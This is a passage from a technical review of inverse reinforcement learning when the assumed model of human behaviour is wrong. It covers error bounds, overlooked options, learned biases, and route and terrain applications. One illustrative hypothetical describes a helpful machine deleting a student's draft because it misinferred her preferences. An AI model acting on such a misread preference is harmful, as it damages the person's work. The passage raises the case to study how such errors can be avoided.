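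Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice. The construction places the quirk exactly on the actions that the observer happened to record. If the interval is narrow enough to keep her overall behaviour close to the model, she rarely chooses anything inside it, so the misleading record would be rare.

Their positive result excludes such cases by making two assumptions. The true parameters must be the only ones that best explain the behaviour, which sets aside the problem of ambiguity. And the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards as the parameters change, with a curvature of at least c everywhere. Roughly, once an action has started to lose its appeal as a parameter rises, it must not become attractive again. Under these conditions,

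average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × (average divergence between the person and the model)

where θ̃ is the inferred parameter list and θ* the true one. The average divergence counts each state according to how often the person visits it.

Let F(θ) measure how badly the assumed model with parameters θ fits the person's behaviour. With unlimited data, the observer chooses θ̃ to minimise F. Because F curves upwards from there, F(θ*) must exceed F(θ̃) by at least (c/2) × ‖θ̃ − θ*‖². But F(θ*) can exceed the lowest value any model could achieve by at most the divergence between the person and the model. Together, these inequalities give the bound. This version of the argument needs the curvature condition only for the assumed model, which an engineer can examine, and not for the person.

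The bound also explains the two numerical examples above. For a Boltzmann choice between two options, the curvature is p(1 − p). It is 0.25 around p = 0.5, so 2/c is 8, and about 0.0001 at p = 0.9999, so 2/c is about 20,000. If the model predicts 0.51 and the person's actual rate is 0.49, the divergence is 0.0008 and the squared error in the preference is 0.0064. If the model predicts 0.999 and the person's actual rate is 0.9999, the divergence is slightly smaller, 0.0007, but the squared error is 5.3, more than 800 times as large.

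The STARC distance gives the opposite result. It is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, as long as this is the only decision. So the pessimistic and optimistic results are compatible partly because they measure different things. Skalse and Abate check whether the inferred reward ranks policies correctly, while Hong and colleagues measure the error in its parameters. Neither measure converts directly to minutes lost. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some new environments could greatly amplify a small parameter error, so they don't try to bound the resulting loss.

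### How large are the constants?

Hong and colleagues also apply their bound to people with mistaken beliefs about the dynamics. If the person's beliefs and the model's differ by at most Δ in any state, adding up the differences over all outcomes, the average divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) / (1 − γ)² × Δ

Hong and colleagues' bound on the error in the inferred reward is proportional to the error in the model of the human, whereas in Skalse and Abate's theorem the smallest mistake in that model removes the guarantee. The results differ because Hong and colleagues assume that behaviour uniquely determines the reward parameters, which rules out a very different reward that fits the behaviour equally well.

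But the constant can be very large. In one of the paper's test environments, the agent has five actions, the largest reward is 3 and γ is 0.98, so the constant is 30 / 0.0004, or 75,000. Suppose the agent slips 30% of the time but the person believes it slips 29% of the time. Then Δ is 0.02, and the formula allows a divergence of up to 1,500. For comparison, the move from 0.51 to 0.49 is a divergence of 0.0008. The formula for a mistaken discount factor has a similar constant. So for tasks with a long horizon, proportional growth alone is not very reassuring, and experiments provide stronger evidence.

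The curvature condition can fail too. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which moving up is the best first step when the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. An observer who sees the agent move up can't tell which of the two ranges the reward is in, and a slight change in the model could shift the estimate from one to the other. They warn that someone who relies on the bound without checking this condition could get a catastrophically wrong reward and never notice.

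### Simulated and human pilots

The first experiments used three grids of 32 squares each. A simulated person could go past lava to a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. The observer knew everything except the goal's value, which he had to estimate on a scale from 1 to 4. Some people underestimated their 30% chance of slipping, so they headed for the goal too boldly. Others were short-sighted and settled for the waypoint. In all three grids, the error in the estimated value grew less than proportionally with the divergence between the person and the model.

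The next tests used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown was the pad's horizontal position, and each estimate of it used 10,000 observations. The simulated pilots either misjudged how strongly the engines accelerated the craft or had not finished training. The pattern was the same as in the earlier tests.

Finally, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing a simplified version and trained a single policy to imitate them all. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. An observer who assumed they were competent pilots would presumably place the pad too close to the crash. The researchers then mixed the model of a near-optimal pilot with the human policy in different proportions. The error shrank as the human policy's share increased, and no small mismatch led to a terrible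 estimate.

These results from 2022 are evidence that the worst cases are not typical, at least in small tasks. But in each task the observer had to infer only one number, from a range that included the true value, so it could not infer the strange rewards on which the pessimistic theorems depend. The mixing procedure also moves the model directly towards the real human policy. Adding a known bias to a model, such as short-sightedness, may not bring it closer to that policy, because two human biases may partly offset each other, and adding only one of them can make the model's predictions worse.

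Larger mismatches do more damage. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and compared an observer who knew the bias with one who always assumed Boltzmann rationality. They tested both observers in randomly generated environments and in a driving task. The harm from assuming the wrong model was much larger than the differences between biases. In one example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a poor reward nearby because she cannot see a better one further away. The Boltzmann observer concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good, which an observer who knew how far she could see would not.

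### Options the person never considered

A behavioural model also includes an assumption about which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping caught her eye, and who never noticed a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

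More data makes this worse. Suppose the robot considers two hypotheses, that she values the flashy packet 2 units more than the plain one or 2 units less. With β = 1, it expects her to buy the flashy packet 88% of the time under the first hypothesis and 12% under the second, so each purchase multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 7.4, and five purchases multiply them by about 22,000. But the purchases are not evidence for either hypothesis, because she would have bought the only packet she noticed in both cases.

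This error in the behavioural model is large by Hong and colleagues' measure. If she really prefers the plain packet, the robot assigns a probability of 12% to something she always does. But an engineer would probably call it a small mistake, a single packet that she overlooked. The bound depends on how well the model predicts behaviour, and an assumption that is nearly right about the shop can still predict behaviour badly.

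Freedman and colleagues tested mistakes about which options a person has in four simulated grids of 400 squares. They drew random sets of routes, one that the person could choose from and one that the robot assumed she could, and compared the robot's performance with that of a robot that knew her real options. The median loss was zero in every class of mistake they examined, because the robot's beliefs usually did not shift enough to change its behaviour, but the average loss varied a lot. The worst results came when each set contained routes that the other lacked and the best route was in the robot's set only. The largest losses in these cases were about ten times those in the most similar classes. In the extreme case, the person's best available choice is the worst one in the robot's set, and the robot learns the opposite of what she wants.

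Some mistakes about which options a person is choosing from provably do no harm on average. Suppose she would make the same choice from her actual set of options as from the set the robot assumes, and the two sets are just as likely to be the other way round. Then each harmful mismatch is offset by a helpful one in the reverse direction, and the expected loss is zero. Real mistakes are probably less balanced, since an engineer with a full map of the options is more likely to overestimate what people notice than to underestimate it.

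A fifth grid illustrated a more natural bias. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, since people tend to think of a goal as a place to stop. The robot assumed that she had also considered a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. Every route she considered crossed some lava, so her demonstration did too, and the robot misjudged how much she minded it. The loss was 0.666, where reaching the goal was worth 2.

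If the person does something that the robot's model rules out, the model must be wrong, and Freedman and colleagues suggest that the robot should then fall back on a safe default policy. The robot can't detect the mismatch this way when a shopper overlooks a packet, because the model still allows whatever the shopper chooses instead.

### Limiting the error instead of modelling it

An engineer can also state only how much reward people lose through their mistakes, without specifying how they make them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) starts from a declared limit on each demonstrator's loss and keeps every reward function under which each demonstrator's policy falls short of the best policy by no more than her limit.

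Suppose the commuter who always takes the 30-minute motorway route instead of the 25-minute back road cares only about time. An engineer declares that she loses at most 6 minutes by doing so. Her neighbour has the same preferences but always takes the back road, and the engineer declares that he loses at most 2 minutes. The motorway must then be somewhere between 6 minutes worse than the back road and 2 minutes better. That range includes the true value, 5 minutes worse, which an observer who assumed that the commuter was optimal would have excluded.

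More demonstrators can only narrow the range. Kim and colleagues prove that it shrinks towards the rewards under which the truly best policy is optimal, if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to that policy and their declared limits are small. They also give conditions under which a sufficiently varied group is enough, even if no member is close to optimal. They then construct sets of demonstrations on which their bound becomes arbitrarily small, while the error of a maximum-entropy method and of a method based on ranking the demonstrators stays fixed. These are again specially built cases, so they don't show how often the older methods fail.

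All of this holds only if the declared limits are true. If the engineer had allowed the commuter a loss of only 3 minutes, he would have ruled out her real preferences, and no further demonstrations could have restored them. He cannot work out from the mornings she took the motorway whether 3 or 6 minutes is the right limit.

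## Can human biases be learned from data instead of assumed?

A commuter who takes the motorway for 30 minutes when the back road takes 25 may like motorways or may have misjudged the times, and her driving record is consistent with both explanations. An engineer needs information beyond that record to tell which is right. Researchers have tried listing likely biases in advance, observing people in tasks where the reward is known, training on behaviour labelled with rewards, and asking the person directly.

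### Listing the biases

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, write the possible biases into the model, including false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. In hyperbolic discounting, a reward d steps away is divided by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. With k = 1 and steps of a day, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.2 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.4, so she plans to wait for the $110. When the thirtieth day comes, she switches to the $100, which an agent with an ordinary discount factor would never do.

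Their invented agent Alice sets off towards a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way, even though an identical shop was closer to where she started. If she simply preferred doughnuts, she would have gone to the closer shop, and if she simply preferred the café, she would have kept walking. The model can explain her route as random error, or by treating her as a "naive" discounter who doesn't foresee her own temptation. A "sophisticated" discounter would foresee it and take a longer route that avoids the shop.

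If Alice is naive, the observer can learn quite a lot from her lapse. Suppose k = 1, the doughnut shop is 10 steps from her starting point and the café is 12. Let D and V be the values of the doughnut and the vegetarian meal. She sets off for the café only if V/13 is greater than D/11, and she gives in at the shop door only if V/3 is less than D. The meal must therefore be worth between 1.18 and 3 times as much to her as the doughnut. Had she resisted, the observer would have learned only that it was worth more than 3 times as much. The estimate depends on k, however, and with k = 0.1 the same walk implies that the meal is worth between 1.1 and 1.2 times as much as the doughnut. Evans and colleagues infer k along with the other unknowns, so the range is wider than it would be if k were known.

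This method avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem because the list includes no planner that ignores its reward or pursues the opposite. The observer therefore never has to rule out such planners.

Evans and colleagues compared the model's inferences with human judgements. A group of 120 people who had seen evidence that the agent liked the café rated temptation as the most plausible explanation for behaviour like Alice's. Another 71 people, who had not seen such evidence, wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation, and the model also favoured those. In a final test, an agent ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, and 54% of 50 people agreed. The human result is hardly different from an even split, given a margin of error of seven points,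 but a model without inconsistent discounting inferred that she preferred doughnuts.

The participants in these experiments judged the behaviour of fictional agents. The results are evidence that the model interprets behaviour roughly as people do, which is useful if people's interpretations are right. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that those interpretations may be wrong and call for a standard other than human judgement.

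### When a bias reveals more than good judgement

Alice's case illustrates the more general point in *Human irrationality* that a known bias can make behaviour more informative than optimal behaviour. In one of its examples, a person stands near a hole with rewards worth 1 and 4 on either side. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one.

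The same optimism is harmful if the observer doesn't know about it. Suppose, for illustration, that the larger reward is worth 4, a fall is worth −100, and going for either reward carries a 10% chance of a fall, but the optimist believes the chance is 1%. She expects to gain 4 − 1 = 3 from the larger reward, so she goes for it. An observer who knows how bad a fall is, and assumes that she knows the true odds, concludes that the reward must be worth more than 10. A robot acting on that conclusion would take the same risk on her behalf, for an expected loss of 6. An observer who knew how optimistic she was would learn which reward was larger and keep the robot away from the hole.

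A correct list of biases can be very valuable, but an incomplete one may mislead. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer whose list includes impatience but not overconfidence might infer that she enjoys writing late at night. A machine that believed this and wanted to help could delete her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

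### Learning the planner

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data, including any biases. They used a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. Once the network can predict how a person acts on known rewards, the researchers can infer an unknown reward by adjusting it until the network's output matches the person's behaviour.

One approach assumes that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. That is not enough to identify her reward, because the opposite reward, paired with a planner that minimizes reward, would fit her behavior equally well. The approach therefore needs one of two further assumptions. The first is that the observer already knows her reward in some tasks, and can learn her planner there and use it to infer her reward in other tasks. The second is that she is close to optimal. In that case, researchers first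 train a network that models her planner to imitate an optimal agent, then adjust the network and the rewards together to fit her behavior.

The demonstrators were all simulated and moved around random 14 by 14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One demonstrator was optimal, two were discounters (one naive and one sophisticated), and the others were short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each also had a noisy version that chose by the Boltzmann rule. The researchers had 8,000 policies for each kind of demonstrator, and the version of the method with known rewards trained on 7,000 of them. Each method's score was the percentage of the maximum true reward that a perfect planner earned when it used the inferred reward.

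| Simulated demonstrator | Network trained on optimal agents | Network trained on Boltzmann agents | Planner learned from known rewards | Planner learned from a near-optimal start | Exact planner, optimality assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| Naive, noisy | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Overconfident, noisy | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |
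| Underconfident, noisy | 86.7 | 91.3 | 91.2 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming one. The gain was largest for noisy discounters, where learning from known rewards raised the score from 77.3% to 98.5% for the naive kind and from 74.5% to 98.8% for the sophisticated kind. But even with seven thousand labelled examples of a person's bias, the planner learned from known rewards did slightly worse than the Boltzmann assumption for noisy overconfident demonstrators and only matched it for noisy underconfident ones.

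Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the bias helped much less than using a neural network as the planner hurt. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner scored 98.1%, about ten points more than either learned planner. It also beat both learned planners for all five biased demonstrators without noise, even though it assumed they were optimal. Shah and colleagues suggest that this assumption does well here because a biased demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square has revealed where it is, and the exact planner needs little other information. An observer can therefore misread most of the preferences and still score well on this task. But the exact planner did far worse than the learned ones for several of the noisy demonstrators, so the conclusion doesn't hold in every case.

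The experiment also directly demonstrates the impossibility theorem. When Shah and colleagues left out the near-optimal start and trained the planner and rewards together from scratch, the inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum. Yet this version was the best at predicting what an optimal demonstrator would do after the walls had moved, with 72.4% accuracy compared with 63.6% for the version with the near-optimal start. Choosing between the two by predictive accuracy would therefore have favored the version whose inferred rewards were nearly useless.

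Near-optimality is a strong assumption about someone who is new to a task. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that the person improves. In one setting her average regret shrinks towards zero, and in the other her behaviour approaches that of an experienced Boltzmann-rational agent. A commuter who has just moved to town and is trying out both roads might fit this description, but one who settled on the motorway in her first week and never tried the back road again would not, because she has stopped learning. The paper proves guarantees for some inference methods and shows that no guarantees are possible for others.

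### Training on labelled behaviour

An engineer with enough examples of behaviour with known rewards may not need a model of the planner. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour. The training data for each task consist of recorded behaviour and a sample of states labelled with their true rewards. The trained network then predicts rewards for new people from their behaviour.

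They prove that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the prediction approaches the average reward of everyone in the training population who behaves the same way. As with Lazzati and Metelli's average reward, the best policy for this average also has the highest expected value.

Suppose the labels show that, of 1,000 commuters who take the slower motorway, 300 like motorways and 700 have misjudged the times. As before, the motorway leaves those who like it 3 minutes better off and the others 5 minutes worse off. On average it is worth

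0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 5 = −2.6 minutes

so the car should take the back road. It will be wrong for 300 of the 1,000, since nothing in their behaviour distinguishes them, but no other rule does better on average. The labels have supplied the odds between the two explanations, which no amount of watching could. The odds are right only for people drawn from the same population and observed in the same way. In a town where most people on the motorway enjoy it, the same car would usually choose the wrong road.

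Schwarzer and colleagues tested the method on simulated robot arms, with scripted demonstrators that often performed very badly. Some moved at random most of the time. Others circled a point on the opposite side of the table from the real goal. In a task that required picking up an object and carrying it to a goal, some reached towards the goal without touching the object. A policy trained on rewards inferred from these reaching demonstrations scored 0.82, where 1 means being at the goal throughout and 0 means getting no closer to it. A policy trained on the true reward scored 0.90. Three standard imitation methods scored zero or less, but unlike this method they had no labelled examples, so the comparison mostly measures the value of the labels.

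Consistent errors did less harm than heavy noise. If a demonstrator always points to the mirror image of the goal, the network can identify the goal exactly once it has seen enough examples to learn the rule. This is encouraging for learning systematic human biases, such as always underestimating how long a journey takes.

The main experiments used 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each, or 12.8 million labels. With that much data, rewards inferred from the circling demonstrators scored 0.93 when the arm only had to reach the goal and 0.78 when it had to carry an object there. With 80 tasks and 100 labels each, the scores fell to 0.50 and 0.02. Labelling the goal's position instead required far less data, and 80 tasks with one label each gave scores of 0.93 and 0.76. But this works only if the engineer already knows that a position is enough to describe what people want in the task.

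Schwarzer and colleagues also reran the 2019 grid experiment. For every kind of demonstrator, a version of their method that sees the demonstrator's whole policy came close to the maximum and did at least as well as Shah and colleagues' known-reward method. The poor 2019 results therefore seem to have come largely from the difficulty of learning a planner and running it in reverse. Unknown biases are no longer much of an obstacle in a small simulated world with thousands of labelled examples.

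### Asking about what the person neglected

A person who is teaching a robot to carry a cup of coffee may keep the cup upright every time but pass a laptop at varying distances. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe her with a version of the Boltzmann model that has a separate attention level for each feature:

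P(τ) ∝ exp( Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ) )

Here φᵢ(τ) is the total of feature i along the path τ, θᵢ is how much she values that feature, and βᵢ is how much attention she gives it. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects her behaviour. She might value distance from the laptop at 4 and give it a quarter of her attention, or value it at 1 and give it her full attention, and her demonstrations would look the same. Unlike an error in a single β, which only rescales the reward, this ambiguity changes the features' relative values, so the robot may trade them off wrongly.

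Merker and colleagues' robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. To decide whether a feature varies a lot, it compares the demonstrations with simulated ones in which the demonstrator either cared about the feature or ignored it. A language model first removes features that people would probably consider irrelevant, such as the distance to a fork. The robot then tells the person which feature it is uncertain about and asks for more demonstrations that focus on it. When it learns the reward, it assumes high attention to that feature in the new demonstrations and low attention in the original ones.

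The question adds information that passive observation cannot, because it changes the person's attention but not her preferences. If she still passes close to the laptop after the robot mentions it, she probably doesn't mind. This assumes that what she does when paying attention reflects what she values, and it relies on the language model's judgement of what people care about. In simulation, asking about the suspected feature recovered the reward better than asking about random features, but the simulated people followed the attention model exactly.

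Merker and colleagues then tested the questions on 12 people, who guided a real robot arm by hand. Each person gave demonstrations after a plain request, after watching the robot's own attempt, and after an explanation that named the neglected feature. The demonstrations given after the explanation improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those given after the plain request made it worse by 0.018, and those given after the robot's attempt made it worse by 0.016.

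Most of this difference came from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. When the researchers applied the same attention weights in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Without the weights, even the demonstrations that followed an explanation made the reward worse, by 0.017. Merker and colleagues argue that the weights are justified only after an explanation, because otherwise the robot has no information about what the person was attending to. That seems right, and it means the question can help even if people's movements hardly change. But with 12 people and such small effects, the study can't establish much about the size of the benefit.

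The explanations also confused some people. When told that the robot was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some kept the arm as far away as they could, while others demonstrated a safe working distance and ended up closer than before. The spread of distances more than doubled, from 0.062 with the plain request to 0.137 with the explanation. The robot's test treats a wide spread as a sign of neglect, so it might have inferred that people were ignoring the feature it had asked about. The explanations always named the right feature, so the effect of naming the wrong one is unknown. The explanations did not significantly reduce people's workload, and only five of the 12 participants preferred them.

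### Where would the labels come from?

Merker and colleagues could measure improvement because they had told participants to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from people and electronics. They treated these four aims as equally important and called the result the true reward. In the experiments by Shah and colleagues and by Schwarzer and colleagues, the true reward came from the simulator. Schwarzer and colleagues call learning from estimated rewards an important open problem.

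Assigned tasks provide labels, and researchers have used them to estimate how noisy people's choices are and what people wrongly believe about how a machine responds. An engineer could pay the commuter to reach an office quickly in a driving simulator and see whether she misjudges the journey times. He would then have to assume she makes the same mistakes on her real commute. Shah and colleagues call the assumption that people plan the same way across tasks very strong, because people use different rules of thumb for different tasks. In the simulator, for example, she has had no time to form a habit.

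Labels are also easy to supply where people broadly agree. We know that drivers want to avoid obstacles, for example, and researchers have used that knowledge to estimate how skilled drivers are. But the engineer wants to know whether the commuter likes motorways, and people differ on that. To label her record with her true reward, someone must already have decided whether her choice reflects a preference or a mistake, which is the original question.

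He could ask her, but that requires deciding when to believe her answer. Errors in such decisions pass straight into the learned reward. In the earlier example, 300 of the 1,000 commuters liked motorways. Suppose the people labelling the data accept every excuse, and record half of the 700 mistaken commuters as liking them too. The motorway now appears to be worth

0.65 × 3 − 0.35 × 5 = 0.2 minutes

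so the car takes it, and the commuters lose 2.6 minutes a day on average. Ten times as many labels from the same people would give the same answer with more confidence.

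## What made inverse reinforcement learning work for routes, terrain and flight?

The best-known successes of IRL produced useful behaviour on city streets, on rough ground and in the air, even though the engineers had no labels recording what their demonstrators really wanted and made little attempt to model human biases. These results date from 2006 to 2023, and they depended heavily on choices the engineers made by hand before any learning began.

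### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recorded 25 taxi drivers for twelve weeks and matched more than 100,000 miles of their driving to a map of Pittsburgh. Each of the map's roughly 300,000 road segments is a state, and each turn is an action that always leads where the map shows. The driver receives negative rewards until reaching the destination. The total reward for a route is a weighted sum of 22 features, which count the miles on each type of road and the turns of each kind.

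Ziebart and colleagues assumed that the weights don't depend on the destination, so they could learn a single reward function from trips all over the city. They discarded about 30% of the trips as too short, too noisy or too roundabout. A taxi circling in search of a fare, for example, would not fit a model in which every driver has a destination.

As Abbeel and Ng had shown, a model that matches the drivers' feature totals does as well as they do whatever the true weights are. But very different behaviour can have the same totals. In a companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), Ziebart and colleagues imagine a driver who covers 136.3 miles of motorway and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match those totals by avoiding motorways and bridges on every trip except one, on which it circles the motorway for 136 miles. To exclude such solutions, they chose the distribution over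 routes that matches the totals and is otherwise as evenly spread as possible:

P(route) = exp(−cost of route) / Σ exp(−cost of each possible route)

When the outcome of every turn is certain, this is the maximum causal entropy model. It differs from Boltzmann rationality when routes overlap. Suppose there are three equally good routes, two of which begin on the same road. The formula gives each route a probability of one third. A Boltzmann-rational driver first chooses between two equally good roads, so she takes the third route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time.

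On 7,403 trips not used to train the model, its most likely route matched an average of 78.8% of the driver's route by distance, compared with 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route. It matched at least 90% of the driver's route on 53% of trips, compared with 43% for the fastest-route model and 50% for the Boltzmann model.

### Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, applied the same idea to a worldwide road network of about 200 million states. They trained on 110 million trips and tested on another 10 million from different dates, after removing trips with loops, poor GPS or unusual length. The features included predicted travel time, distance, speed limit, surface and road type. Engineers had already hand-written a cost function that added penalties, such as those for U-turns and unpaved roads, to the predicted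 travel time. Training started from that function and kept every reward at or below zero.

The destination is again a state with zero reward, where the trip ends. Barnes and colleagues learned a reward rather than a policy because people want to go to many places. A policy needs separate instructions for every destination, so its size grows with the square of the number of road segments. A reward function needs only one number for each turn, which can be stored in advance and used by a fast route-finding algorithm. The learned reward does transfer, but only to new destinations on the same roads.

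Worldwide, the learned reward produced exactly the driver's route on 49.6% of trips. The hand-tuned costs managed 42.8%, and the fastest route 38.9%.

Barnes and colleagues also compared behavioural models in nine cities. In their own model, the driver weighs up all possible routes for a limited number of road segments and then follows the best one. A limit of zero gives the optimality model, a limit of one gives Boltzmann rationality, and no limit gives maximum entropy. With the most flexible reward function, these three models matched 46.8%, 49.9% and 50.1% of driving routes, respectively. Their own model matched 50.3%, a lead over maximum entropy that could plausibly be chance (p = 0.051). Switching from a weighted sum of features to the most flexible reward function raised their model's score from 45.5% to 50.3%.

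So it hardly mattered which model of noisy choice the observer assumed. This fits Skalse and Abate's result that the Boltzmann model is robust under their lenient test, since a route planner needs only the best route. The optimality model, which fails that test, also did worst here. With a weighted sum of features, it did no better than the hand-tuned costs.

The most flexible reward function has a separate adjustment for every road segment, 360 million parameters in all. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private property because it had a gate, although the gate is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and training gave that segment a large positive adjustment that cancelled the penalty for private roads. The adjustment reflected an error in the map, not a preference for that road. If an engineer later corrected the map but kept the adjustment, the reward function would overvalue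 the road.

### Why the ambiguity does no harm on a road map

Potential shaping was dangerous for the delivery robot because the engineer planned with a different discount factor from the demonstrator's. The route planner has no discounting at all. Adding shaping to every step of a route from home to a destination d changes the total by

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(home)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(d) − Φ(last)] = Φ(d) − Φ(home)

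The intermediate potentials cancel, so the penalty changes by the same amount for every route between the two places. If home has a potential of 5 and work a potential of 3, the penalties for the commuter's three routes rise from 28, 30 and 32 to 30, 32 and 34. If the motorway closes, the back road is still 2 minutes better than the ring road, because the closure removes some routes without changing the order of the others.

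Without discounting, one reward function can also serve every destination. Suppose drivers and planner both used γ = 0.99, and shaping had left a potential of 10 at a place that was never a destination in the data. When someone asks for a route there, the planner sets the reward after arrival to zero, so it never subtracts the potential. The potential would add 8.2 to a route of 20 segments but only 7.4 to one of 30, and the planner would wrongly favour routes with fewer segments. With no discounting, it adds 10 to both.

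S'-redistribution makes almost no difference either, because each action has only one possible outcome. It can change only the rewards for impossible moves, such as turning left and ending up on the road to the right.

Skalse and Abate's transfer theorem still applies if a closure makes one of those moves possible. For example, a model might represent a blocked turn as one that leads back to the same junction, and no driver's behaviour has ever revealed the reward for that move. A route planner avoids this problem by deleting the turn. A new road is harder because nobody has driven on it. The planner has to estimate its reward from its speed limit, length and other features, which works only if those features capture what drivers care about.

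The zero reward fits any behavior under the optimality model, but it fits very badly under the maximum entropy model. Suppose a driver has two choices at every junction and each segment carries a penalty of c. Each extra segment doubles the number of possible routes and multiplies the weight of each one by exp(−c). If c is below ln 2 (about 0.69), the longer routes together always outweigh the shorter ones, and the model predicts that the driver never arrives. Barnes and colleagues prove the general result and saw training become unstable when rewards came close to zero. Their own model avoids the instability, and starting from sensible penalties keeps it well away from a zero reward.

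However, travel times on real roads are not deterministic. The commuter's motorway jams on 20% of mornings, but the planner uses a single travel time predicted from past traffic. It therefore treats a road that always takes 28 minutes the same as one that takes 20 minutes on 80% of mornings and 60 on the rest, because both average 28. The engineers avoided S'-redistribution by assuming that drivers care about average travel time. If jams become more common, the predicted time rises and the learned weight on minutes still applies, which is reasonable for most people but wrong for someone who dreads jams beyond the delay they cause.

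### The half that does not match

The planner's route differed from the driver's on about half the trips. Most of these mismatches do not seem to have been near misses, even though the average trip has almost 100 road segments and a single different one counts as a failure. The study also measured overlap, dividing the number of segments that the two routes share by the number that appear on either, and this averaged 72% over all trips. If exact matches count as 100%, the rest must average about 45%. For two routes with equally many segments, that means sharing about 62% of them.

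Some of these mismatches are unavoidable, because drivers prefer different routes. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* reports a survey of 21 students, who were asked which of seven routes they would take on a familiar trip in conditions ranging from rush hour to fresh snow. No route got more than eight votes in any condition, so a planner that recommends one route could match at most 38% of the students. Only six students chose the same route in every condition. In 2008, Google Maps recommended a route that never got more than two students' votes. Without a similar ceiling for the worldwide data, nobody can tell whether 49.6% is close to the best possible score.

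Other mismatches may be missed turns, errands or bad habits. The route record doesn't distinguish these from preferences, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann gave. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that, even after careful filtering, their model will learn some rewards that don't reflect what users want.

The matches are also ambiguous, because all the trips came from people who had the app's navigation switched on, and many of them presumably followed its advice. A driver's trip reveals little about her preferences if she does what the app suggests, and training a reward on that trip partly reproduces the previous planner. If the company later retrained on trips that followed the new advice, agreement could rise without anyone's commute improving.

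The study therefore measured agreement with routes, which is evidence of good imitation, but it did not measure how well the reward describes anyone's preferences. A reward function trained in one region predicted routes less well in others. This may be because tastes differ between regions, or because the features miss differences in roads and map errors. Mistakes matter little in any case, since a driver who dislikes a suggested route can ignore it.

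### Rough ground

An off-road robot starts without a map of costs, and its engineers often can't say what the costs should be. *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2010) describes work on Crusher, an autonomous vehicle that can cross ditches, boulders and dense vegetation. Its planner needed costs that determined, for example, how much vegetation to drive through to avoid a small ditch. Good off-road drivers find such trade-offs hard to specify, but they can show the robot a good path.

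The learning algorithm gives each patch of ground a cost based on what the sensors detect there. It then compares the expert's path with the path that the planner would choose. If the planner's path crosses more bushes than the expert's, the algorithm raises the cost of bushes, and if it crosses fewer, the algorithm lowers that cost. It repeats these steps until the planner's paths resemble the expert's. To exclude a cost of zero everywhere, Silver and colleagues require the expert's path to have a lower total cost than any other path, by a margin that grows with the difference between the two paths. They also require every cost to be positive, as most path planners do.

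The planner again has a fixed goal, no discounting and deterministic moves. Attaching costs to places rather than moves rules out most of the remaining potential shaping. On a grid where the robot can move to any of the eight neighbouring squares, only a constant potential keeps the costs in this form, and it leaves them unchanged.

Different costs can still explain the same optimal behaviour. Suppose grass costs 1 per metre, and the expert drives 30 metres around a thicket instead of 10 metres through it. The thicket must cost at least 3 per metre, but it could cost 300. If she drives straight through a similar thicket when the way around is 80 metres, the cost can be at most 8. A robot choosing between such a thicket and a 50-metre detour still can't be sure what she would do, but its estimate of the thicket's cost can no longer be wildly wrong. Good coverage here depends on showing the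 robot choices between routes with similar costs, which a demonstrator can do on purpose.

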